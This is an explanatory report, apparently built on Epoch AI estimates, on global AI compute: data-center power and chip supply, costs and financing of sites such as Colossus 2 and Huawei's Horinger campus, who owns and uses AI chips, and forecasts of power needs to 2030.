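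Advanced packaging, the step that joins logic and memory, seems to be less of a constraint, though the evidence is mostly TSMC's own statements. A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 850 square millimeters, so designers put more dies in each package. TSMC already mass-produces packages more than five times that size and says its yields are very good. It plans to reach 14 times that size in 2028, equivalent to a square about 11 cm on each side. Larger packages are riskier because a single failure can waste all the logic and memory inside.

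Chip output is growing quickly despite these shortages. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the second-quarter total.

### Horinger, where chips are scarcer than electricity

In China, electricity is easier to get than AI chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy and the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors. US export controls keep the best chips and chipmaking machines out of China. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing adds to the scarcity by telling Chinese technology companies to use NVIDIA hardware only in their overseas operations.

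Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Its four AI buildings, three of which are running, have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these provide 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. When the paper came out in November, that was equal to about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2, which lowers the figure to 5.5%.

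| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 1,246 MW | 14% |
| H100e per GW | 0.48 million | 1.18 million | 40% |
| Compute | 81,000 H100e | 1,475,000 H100e | 5.5% |

Horinger gets less compute per gigawatt than a site full of H100s would (0.69 million H100e). Huawei could make up for its inefficient chips by using more electricity, and would need about 3.1 GW to match Colossus 2. But it would also need 1.9 million of its 910C chips, at 0.76 H100e each, and by the end of March 2026 it had sold 907,000 in total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips of all types in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e, which is less than Colossus 2 in Tennessee already has.

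HBM is again the main cause. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Chinese factories are only starting to make it. Half of the chips Huawei makes this year will use slower memory, which suits the first stage of inference (reading the prompt) better than the second (writing the answer). If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028.

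Efficiency at Horinger may get worse. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that a fifth AI building will add 135 MW in early 2028 but only 37,000 H100e, or 0.27 million per gigawatt. The building will use a newer chip, the Ascend 950DT, which is slower at 8-bit arithmetic than the 910C. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's logic dies, but the 950DT depends more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. The 950DT also has smaller dies, probably because SMIC would get too many defects in large ones.

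Some of the racks at Horinger are probably empty. Epoch AI assumes that 76% are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district, so it expects about 216 MW of IT power when the fourth building opens, not 286 MW. The vacancy is consistent with a chip shortage, but because the rate covers the whole district, it could also reflect weak demand for ordinary data centers.

Developers in Inner Mongolia are still building for more chips than they can get. DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale site there and wants to start with at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips, but the schedule depends on Huawei's output, according to TechNode (2026). At Horinger's power per chip, these would use less than 300 MW, yet they would take half of the roughly 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. The energy company Envision opened a campus in August with a planned capacity of 2 GW, according to the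 state-owned Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Converting those gigawatts into compute at American ratios of compute to power would give far too high a number.

Imports could quickly increase China's computing power. CFR estimates that 3 million NVIDIA H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The chips would need roughly 4.4 GW of IT power.

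### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates the cost of a site from its IT power:

**$26 billion per GW for computing equipment + $12 billion per GW for construction = $38 billion per GW**

Computing equipment means servers and networks, while construction includes land, buildings, power and cooling. A gigawatt of facility power typically costs $30 billion. An earlier version of the model gave $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and the current documentation doesn't explain the change. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang has put the cost of a gigawatt as high as $50 billion, according to The Information.

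Loans for Anthropic's data centers offer a partial check on the estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt for construction. Developers have borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of IT capacity at five sites, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). That is $10.6 billion per gigawatt, with individual sites between $7.7 billion and $13.3 billion. The loans may not cover the full cost, so the $12 billion estimate looks reasonable.

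The equipment estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt may be low. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy "more than 1 GW" of Google TPU systems for Anthropic, which matches the estimate only if the systems total about 1.3 GW. The model also applies the same cost per watt to every site, regardless of its chips or opening date, so it can't reflect a jump in memory prices.

### Three years of doubling

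Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. Newer chips do more arithmetic for the same money, but the chips to fill a gigawatt data center cost about as much as before. If companies double the gigawatts they add each year, they have to nearly double their spending on chips.

The table starts with 4 GW in 2023 because, at $38 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would have cost about as much as the large technology companies actually spent that year. The 4 GW figure isn't an estimate of what they built. The last column comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

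| Year | New IT power, doubling yearly | Cost at $38 billion per GW | Actual capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 GW | $152 billion | $154 billion |
| 2024 | 8 GW | $304 billion | $241 billion |
| 2025 | 16 GW | $608 billion | $416 billion |
| 2026 | 32 GW | $1,216 billion | $777 billion (partly forecast) |

Spending grew fivefold in three years, or about 1.7 times a year, less than the eightfold growth that doubling every year would have produced. Chips also deliver a third more compute per dollar each year, so the new compute bought each year is 1.7 × 1.33 ≈ 2.3 times the previous year's, close to the 2.5 times that Epoch AI finds from chip sales.

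The match is rough, because these totals include ordinary cloud equipment and leave out other buyers, such as SpaceXAI. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) estimated that AI would make up about 75% of the 2026 total. If the share was lower in 2023, AI spending has grown faster than the total.

Another three years of doubling would take yearly spending from $777 billion to $6.2 trillion in 2029. Analysts expect much less. Vanguard reports a consensus forecast of $1.1 trillion in 2027 and about the same each year through 2030. If that is right, and the cost per gigawatt stays flat, companies will add about the same number of gigawatts each year from 2027 on. The compute added each year would then grow only as fast as chips improve, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 a year. But analysts have underestimated spending before. IEEE ComSoc reported a forecast of just over $600 billion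 for 2026, and less than a year later estimates passed $700 billion.

The size of the economy also limits growth in AI compute. Epoch AI finds that investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. If this investment doubled every year, it would reach about a tenth of GDP by early 2029.

### Cash, shares and debt

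The big technology companies used to pay for data centers out of the cash their businesses bring in. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026. Their capital spending grew about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though starting the fit at a different date can move that estimate a quarter either way. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow, while Microsoft's wouldn't until 2028.

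Beyond that point, the need for outside money grows fast. The ratio of spending to cash flow grows by a factor of 1.70 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.38 a year, so the five companies would need outside money for 28% of their spending one year after the crossing and 48% after two years. The investment bank Jefferies sees a similar trend, with capital spending rising from 41% of operating cash flow in 2023 to 92% in 2026, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

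Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, but capital spending left only $1.2 billion of it, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026).

Companies have already raised money from investors. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder. FactSet (2026) reports that companies are also using large leases. All five companies remain profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over its working life, and all but Oracle have large cash reserves.

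AI developers such as Anthropic have much less cash than the hyperscalers. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026, Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt for that plan.

Most of it pays for the TPUs. A company set up for this one deal borrows the $34.5 billion in stages as the racks arrive, buys them and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the racks, and Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Nobody guarantees the other $4.5 billion. The lenders of that part get 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part, and are repaid last.

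The data center loans have a similar structure. At each of the five sites, a project company borrows money to build the data center and then rents it to Fluidstack, a cloud company that serves Anthropic. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders at one site, Lake Mariner, still charge 7.75% interest, and Epoch AI suspects they are worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's guarantee.

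Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the compute of leading AI companies. Lenders were willing to take a risk on Anthropic before its revenue justified it. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at 6% takes about $8 billion a year, nearly all the revenue Anthropic was bringing in when it announced the plan. By May 2026, its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, so the same payments would take about a sixth of it.

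That growth also makes Anthropic an unusually good borrower, yet Broadcom guaranteed 87% of the equipment loan. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW this way through 2028. At $26 billion per gigawatt, 20 GW of equipment would cost $520 billion, and guaranteeing the same share would commit Broadcom to about $450 billion. The guarantees also concentrate risk, because a slump in AI revenue would hurt Anthropic's ability to pay, the resale value of the racks and Broadcom's own sales at the same time.

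In its introduction to a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information calls capital, not compute, the main bottleneck. These companies rent out AI chips and are far smaller than the hyperscalers, so money can easily be their tightest limit while Google and Microsoft are still waiting for memory chips.

### If demand disappoints

Companies can borrow to fund AI investment, but they eventually have to repay the debt from AI revenue. The analyst Dubach calculates in *AI Capex Arms Race* that direct AI revenue covers about 15% of AI capital spending. He cites David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia, who estimates that the industry needs $600 billion a year in revenue to justify its spending, compared with the $50–100 billion it earns.

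Those revenue figures are quickly becoming outdated, since Anthropic and OpenAI alone were earning at a combined rate of more than $70 billion a year by May. Comparing one year's revenue with one year's spending also makes the finances look worse than they are, because chips work for several years. Even so, revenue has to grow several times over to pay for the capacity companies have already ordered.

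Buying compute a year or two ahead is risky because small errors in a growth forecast compound. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, says small changes in monthly growth lead to very different outcomes, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). If a company orders enough chips for revenue to grow 10% a month, or 9.8-fold over two years, but growth turns out to be 7% a month, revenue grows only 5.1-fold and the company has paid for nearly twice the capacity it needs.

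By late October, investors' fears about slow data center construction and poor returns had driven SK Hynix's shares down by just over half from their mid-year peak. The Bank of Korea warned that South Korea's exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if American technology companies cut back. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also points to the risk of overcapacity in memory. Factories that companies start building during a shortage can open after it has ended.

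Limits on how much AI subscribers can use don't necessarily mean that demand exceeds the supply of compute. As an expert explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, a provider needs limits even without a shortage, because a customer who pays a flat $20 a month can use more than $20 worth. Chip orders are also indirect evidence of demand, because they reflect what AI companies expect to sell.

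If companies overbuilt, they would probably rent out their existing compute at lower prices and order less new compute, so installed compute would stay high but additions to it would fall sharply.

### How to tell which constraint binds

Growth rates are a poor guide to the bottleneck. A course page at Stanford compares several inputs and picks energy as the limit because it grows most slowly, at 15% a year. It concludes that the supply of compute grows at 15% too. New compute has actually grown about 2.5 times a year, because AI can take a larger share of an input even when the total grows slowly. It is more useful to look at what sits unused:

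| Observation | Likely constraint |
|---|---|
| Delivered chips wait months for a place to run | Power or unfinished buildings |
| Halls with power and cooling have empty racks | Chips, memory or networking |
| Buyers cancel orders while customers still want more compute | Money |
| Buyers cancel orders while working chips sit idle | Demand |

Chips normally take about a quarter to go from sale to operation, and a new hall takes time to fill, so only longer delays are good evidence of a shortage of power or chips. Which one limits growth can also differ between companies and countries. CSIS reported that hyperscalers had more chips than they could run, which suggests they were short of power. A shortage of chips seems more likely around Horinger, where the data center district is partly empty.

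Where idle equipment is hard to see, prices can help identify the scarcest input, because its sellers can charge the most. SK Hynix's 80% margin suggests that memory was the scarcest input in late 2026. Electricity prices are a weaker signal of scarcity because of price caps and connection queues.

Neither money nor demand appeared to be limiting orders. TSMC's customers were still asking for more in October, and at the end of November memory buyers were signing five-year contracts and paying billions of dollars in advance.

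## From individual sites to the world's total AI compute

No public list covers every building that holds AI chips. The chips are easier to count, because a few companies design nearly all of them and the largest ones publish detailed accounts. Estimates of the world's total AI compute therefore start from chip sales:

**chips sold = revenue from that chip ÷ its average price**

NVIDIA reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter but doesn't consistently break it down by chip. Epoch AI divides the revenue among the chips using executives' comments to investors, and takes prices from press reports and analysts. For the third quarter of 2025, it estimates that NVIDIA sold $23.3 billion worth of B300s at about $43,000 each, or 541,000 chips. Each has 2.53 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so together they provide 1.37 million H100e.

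Other companies disclose less. Google doesn't publish TPU numbers, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides that by a per-chip price calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. The figures for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain, and are based on one company statement and the size of known Trainium sites. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts. Epoch AI says most of its estimates for one chip type in one quarter could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The count leaves out small makers such as Groq, Cerebras and Intel.

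NVIDIA's shipment figures provide one good test of the method. Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. In H100e the two errors partly cancel, and the model's total is about 7% too low. Such errors can arise from the price assumed per chip. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which would pay for 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

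By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e in total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of those chips were not yet running. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware, and later cut that to weeks. But NVIDIA can record a sale before the cloud company has the chips, for example when it sells to a server maker. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if the delay is two quarters.

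### Checking the total against power and known sites

Every chip has a power rating, so the same sales data give an estimate of the world's AI power capacity. The chips in the sales table that Epoch AI published in January 2026 have a combined rating of about 11.9 GW. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and conversion losses:

**11.9 GW × 2.5 ≈ 30 GW of facility power**

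That is close to the peak demand of New York State (31 GW) and well above that of the Netherlands (19 GW).

The estimate is probably a little high for sites that were already running. A multiplier of 2.5 suits a site with a peak PUE of 1.4, but hyperscalers own most of the chips, and at their peak PUE of 1.2 the multiplier is closer to 2.1. The installation lag also lowers the figure. Chips sold by the end of September 2025 are rated at 10.9 GW in total, and those sold by the end of June at 8.8 GW. Depending on the lag and the multiplier, the capacity in operation at the end of 2025 was between 18 and 27 GW. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, expected about 21 GW for that year.

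The 30 GW figure comes from the same sales figures as the chip count, so it can't be used to confirm that count. Known sites are a better check because their power estimates come mostly from cooling equipment, permits and company statements, which are independent of NVIDIA's revenue. Epoch AI estimates that, as of December 3, 2026, the sites in its database covered 46% of the total deployed compute derived from chip sales, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

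If that is right, the world has about 2.2 times as much compute as the known sites, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3 times. The missing sites include many under 100 MW, which are easy to overlook but add up. The database also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and it covers the United States better than other countries.

The two methods can also be compared in gigawatts. The known sites have 20.4 GW of facility power, and dividing by 0.46 gives a world total of about 44 GW in late 2026, with a range of 26 to 68 GW. In the chip-based estimate, AI compute grew about 2.6 times in the past year. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.25, so power roughly doubled, from at most 27 GW to at most 56 GW. The 44 GW figure is probably too low, because the missing sites tend to have older chips that need more power for the same compute. The two methods therefore agree about as closely as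 their wide ranges allow.

This check has limits. A coverage figure above 100% would have exposed a mistake, but almost any figure below that is plausible. The compute estimates for most sites also depend on assumptions, drawn from the sales data, about which chips the owner has.

### Seven months or nine

Epoch AI has published two widely quoted figures for the growth of AI compute. In January 2026, it reported growth of 3.3 times a year, a doubling every seven months (90% confidence interval six to eight months). In October, it reported 2.5 times a year, a doubling every nine months. Both figures are for new compute, the capacity of the chips sold each quarter. They differ because the January trend starts in 2022 and the October trend starts in 2024.

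NVIDIA's sales show why the starting date matters so much. These figures add up its chips in the January table, for the same quarter of each year:

| Third quarter | NVIDIA compute sold (H100e) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | – |
| 2023 | 343,000 | 4.6× |
| 2024 | 832,000 | 2.4× |
| 2025 | 2,373,000 | 2.9× |

Growth averages 3.2 times a year over all three years, close to the January figure, but only 2.6 times over the last two. The difference comes from a surge in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates growth across all makers that year at roughly 6 times.

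The 2023 surge began from a very small base and is unlikely to repeat, so the slower rate is the better starting point for a forecast. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since the October analysis used data only through July, when NVIDIA had not yet recorded any revenue from Rubin.

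Some of the confusion comes from unrelated trends that happen to have the same doubling times:

| Growth per year | Doubling time | What grew |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 7 months | New compute, 2022–2025 |
| 2.5× | 9 months | New compute, since 2024 |
| 3.3× | 7 months | Compute of the largest single site, since August 2024 |
| 2.5× | 9 months | Performance of leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to March 2025 |
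| 2.3× | 10 months | Installed compute from NVIDIA chips, since 2019 (an older estimate) |

The fourth row comes from Pilz and colleagues, and the last from Epoch AI. None of these trends can stand in for another.

### New and installed compute

The trend line in the January analysis is fitted to quarterly sales, although the headline refers to "total available computing capacity", which sounds like installed compute. Installed compute is the running total of those sales, minus retired chips.

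If new compute grows by the same factor every year, installed compute eventually grows by that factor too, but it takes time to settle. Suppose sales start at 1 unit and grow 2.5 times a year:

| Year | New compute | Installed compute | Growth of installed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5× |
| 3 | 6.25 | 9.75 | 2.8× |
| 4 | 15.6 | 25.4 | 2.6× |

Epoch AI estimates that 2.7 times as much AI compute was added in 2025 as in 2024, and that total installed compute tripled. The total grew faster than the yearly additions because an earlier surge had already made those additions large relative to the total.

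Fast growth also keeps the chips young. Once installed compute grows by 2.5 times a year, last year's total is only 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40% of this year's. Ignoring retirements:

**share under one year old = 1 − 1 ÷ 2.5 = 60%**

Installed compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the total at the end of the year had been added that year. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips first shipped in late 2024. By the end of September 2025, they made up 54% of all the NVIDIA compute sold since the start of 2022, although NVIDIA had sold nearly twice as many H100s and H200s as Blackwell chips.

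Retirements hardly affect the total for the same reason. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them, but chips sold in 2022 and 2023 come to only about 1.6 million H100e, so scrapping all of them by the end of 2025 would have removed 8% of the 20 million sold.

Installed compute responds slowly to changes in sales. If 60 of 100 installed units were new this year and sales stayed flat, the total would still grow by a factor of 1.6 next year and 1.4 the year after. If sales instead fell by half, it would grow by a factor of 1.3 next year.

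### The largest campus is a few percent of the total

At the end of 2025, the largest site was New Carlisle in Indiana, with 470,000 H100e according to Epoch AI. That was about 3% of the 16 million H100e running worldwide at the time, or 4% if only 12 million were running. The table uses the one-quarter lag throughout. The total for 2026 assumes that installed compute grew 2.5 to 3 times during the year.

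| Date | Largest site (H100e) | World total in operation (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 100,000 (Colossus 1) | 5.0 million | 2.0% |
| End of 2025 | 470,000 (New Carlisle) | 16 million | 2.9% |
| December 2026 | 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 40–48 million | 3.1–3.7% |

The five largest sites by power together have about 4.9 million H100e, only 10–12% of the world's total AI compute. Most of the total is at sites that rankings don't include.

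Because the share is so small, the record can change a lot without affecting the total. In February 2025, SpaceXAI doubled the record by expanding Colossus 1 from 100,000 to 200,000 H100e. Chipmakers sold about 2.7 million H100e that quarter, so the expansion took less than 4% of them.

Total AI compute can also grow while the record for the largest site stays unchanged. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected no site to pass Colossus 2 for 15 months. If the world's compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would triple in that time, as companies filled many smaller sites and brought others up to the size of the largest.

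The record can also keep rising while growth in the total slows. If chip sales were flat but one company put a larger share of its purchases on a single campus, the record would still climb. Since 2024, the record has grown faster than the total, partly because companies have concentrated their chips in this way. Over three years, the record's growth rate of 3.3 times a year would multiply compute by 36, while the total's rate of 2.5 times a year would multiply it by 16. Using the record's rate to project the total would therefore give more than twice the right answer, even if both trends held.

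### More compute from the same power

How much compute an owner gains by replacing old chips within the same power supply depends on which chips they are. The figures here use only each chip's own power rating, from Epoch AI's table:

| Chip | H100e per chip | Power rating | H100e per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 | 0.14 | 340 W | 0.4 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 0.32 | 400 W | 0.8 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1.0 | 700 W | 1.4 |
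| NVIDIA B200 | 2.53 | 1,200 W | 2.1 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.33 | 960 W | 2.4 |

Replacing A100s with B200s gives 2.7 times the compute for the same chip power, and going from a TPU v4 to a TPU v7 gives about six times. (For H100s and Blackwells, the gain is 1.8 times once the power for the rest of the equipment is included, not the 1.5 times implied by the table.)

Replacing older chips with B200s would increase the world's total AI compute by a useful but limited amount. Chips sold from 2022 through 2024 have a combined power rating of 5.4 GW and provide 6.9 million H100e. The same power could run 4.5 million B200s, which would provide 11.4 million H100e. The extra 4.5 million H100e equals about three sites the size of Colossus 2. At $37,000 each, the new chips would cost about $167 billion, excluding servers and cooling, and many of the old buildings can't cool such dense racks.

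While chips are scarce, an owner with spare power gets more compute by adding a new chip than by using it to replace an old one. Replacement makes more sense where power is the tighter limit. Replacement could also matter more later, because Blackwell chips take up far more power than the older generations and will eventually become candidates for replacement.

Most growth so far has come from additional power. In the year to September 2025, the total compute of all chips sold to date grew 3.3 times and their combined power rating grew 2.7 times, so their average efficiency improved by about a quarter. A forecast based only on new power would have missed this improvement, and would also miss any site that replaced its chips without changing its grid connection.

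### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. NVIDIA doesn't publish sales by customer but has said its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending.

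Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of the total, or roughly 5 million H100e. Epoch AI attributes its lead to TPUs, which are cheap for Google to buy. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google paid Broadcom about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, or $4,400 per H100e, while a B200 buyer paid about $14,600 per H100e. (The TPU price doesn't include what Google spends on designing the chip.)

Using customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

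The 29% that the five companies don't own belongs to SpaceXAI, smaller cloud companies, Chinese companies and a large group of buyers that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* labels only as "Other".

### Who uses them

The number of chips a company owns is a poor guide to how much compute its AI lab uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but their AI labs get only part of them. Google allots about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use its Gemini models. According to outside estimates from mid-2025, Meta used about half of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

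Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading lab used in December 2025. The last column compares the estimates with the 16 million H100e then in operation:

| Lab | Compute used (H100e) | 90% confidence interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
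| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million H100e. That is 22% of the world's AI compute if the total was 16 million H100e, or 30% if a longer installation lag reduced the total to 12 million. The five labs used 38% or 51%, so the labs that people most associate with AI probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, though slightly more than half if the lag was longer.

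The rest runs smaller companies' models, openly released models, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and work in fields such as biology and robotics. Some of it also runs the leading labs' own models. For example, when a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, the chips don't count as OpenAI's. Including them might raise OpenAI's figure by about 25%.

OpenAI's numbers rest on the best evidence because it has published its power capacity, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes this is IT power. If OpenAI meant facility power, its compute would be up to 30% lower.

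OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute grew from about 8% to 11% during 2025. A lab can increase its compute faster than the world does as long as there is other compute for it to take over, sometimes without any construction. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equals a quarter of the compute Anthropic used in December 2025, but the deal added nothing to the world's total. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than new compute is growing worldwide.

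### Research, training and inference

There is no reliable estimate of how the world divides its AI compute among research, training and inference. OpenAI is the only large lab with usable figures. According to Epoch AI, it used about half of its compute in 2025 to develop models and half to run them for its roughly one billion users, while in 2024 development took the larger share.

Development includes much more than the training run that produces a finished model. Most of OpenAI's development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which 23,000 H100e could do in a year using 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization. By this rough calculation, the training run was less than 4% of the work SpaceXAI's December 2025 fleet could do in a year.

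OpenAI's even split may not apply elsewhere. A cloud company that rents chips to businesses may do almost no training, while a new lab with few customers may do almost entirely training. The categories also overlap, because much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, though a lab would count it as development. Owners can also switch chips between uses from one week to the next.

The world's total compute is therefore an upper limit on what is available for training, and the actual amount is much lower. If labs divided their compute differently, the amount used for large training runs could double in a year when the total barely changed, or fall while the total was growing fast.

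### Why peak speed misleads for inference

H100-equivalents count only peak arithmetic, and when a model writes an answer, arithmetic is often not what limits the chip.

For each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. It does only two operations with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so serving one user leaves the arithmetic units nearly idle. Operators therefore serve many users at once, so the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. But the chip also has to store a record of each conversation, called the KV cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer and has to be read again for every token.

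Take an H100, with 80 gigabytes of memory that it can read at 3.35 terabytes per second, and a model that fills 50 gigabytes. That leaves 30 gigabytes for conversations. If each needs 0.1 gigabytes, 300 fit, and if each needs 3 gigabytes, only 10 fit. Either way, the chip reads all 80 gigabytes to produce one token per conversation, which takes about 24 milliseconds:

**300 short conversations ÷ 0.024 s ≈ 12,500 tokens per second**

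**10 long conversations ÷ 0.024 s ≈ 420 tokens per second**

The same chip produces one-thirtieth as much text, although its peak speed hasn't changed. An H200 also counts as one H100e, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory, which it reads at 4.8 terabytes per second. It could hold 30 of the long conversations and would produce about 1,000 tokens per second, almost two and a half times as many as the H100.

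The H20, a chip NVIDIA made for China under US export rules, is a more extreme case. It counts as only 0.15 H100e because its arithmetic is slow, but it has more memory than an H100 and reads it faster. When a model is writing long answers, an H20 can be several times as useful as 0.15 of an H100.

AI agents make the problem worse. An agent may read dozens of files and keep the results of every step, so its conversations are long. SemiAnalysis tested this kind of work and found that the stored conversations strain the chips' memory and overflow into the server's ordinary memory or even its solid-state drives, which are slower. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that no single kind of hardware suits all AI work, because chatbots, computer-using agents and different model designs need very different amounts of arithmetic for each byte of memory and for each byte read. For example, reading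 a long prompt needs a lot of arithmetic, so peak speed matters more for reading the prompt than for writing the answer.

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, as measured by Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. Compute grew 2.6-fold, so agent capacity per H100e rose about 1.8-fold.

That improvement fits the change in the chips on sale. NVIDIA's B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200 it replaced, but both count as 2.53 H100e. Blackwell racks also link many more GPUs than H100 servers do, so operators can spread a large model over more chips and leave more memory on each for conversations. Part of the gain could be a one-time effect of moving to these racks, and a single year of data can't show whether the gain will continue. The 4.6 figure also applies only to agents, and capacity for short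 chats may have grown at a rate closer to that of compute.

Even so, agents may need more capacity than the industry is adding. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* analyzes a hypothetical in which every GB200 and GB300 chip in the world at the end of 2025 runs Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. These 3.4 million chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. The paper concludes that if demand keeps growing as it has, a shortage is likely soon, above all for work with long conversations. Customers who want the best models would then pay more, and everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones.

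## What forecasts say and how well they have held up

Forecasts of AI's growth to 2030 use different measures. Some give the power capacity of data centers in gigawatts, some give the electricity they use in a year, and others give the amount of compute. Some cover only AI, while others include all data centers. Forecasts with very different numbers can therefore predict nearly the same growth.

### The main forecasts

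EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) forecasts how much power the largest training run will need. EPRI is a nonprofit research institute for the electricity industry, and Epoch AI prepared the paper for it. The method starts from the growth of training compute and divides by two trends that reduce the power a run needs:

**growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)**

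Training compute for leading models has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. The paper assumes that hardware efficiency will improve by 33–52% a year and that runs will get 10–20% longer each year. The middle of those ranges gives 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6 times a year, and the paper's own range is 2.2 to 2.9. Its trend line for the largest runs stood at about 80 MW at the start of 2025, which leads to this range for 2030:

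**80 MW × 2.2⁵ ≈ 4 GW**

**80 MW × 2.9⁵ ≈ 16 GW**

These figures are peak facility power for a single run. They would nearly double if the calculation started from 150 MW, the capacity of the site where xAI trained Grok 3.

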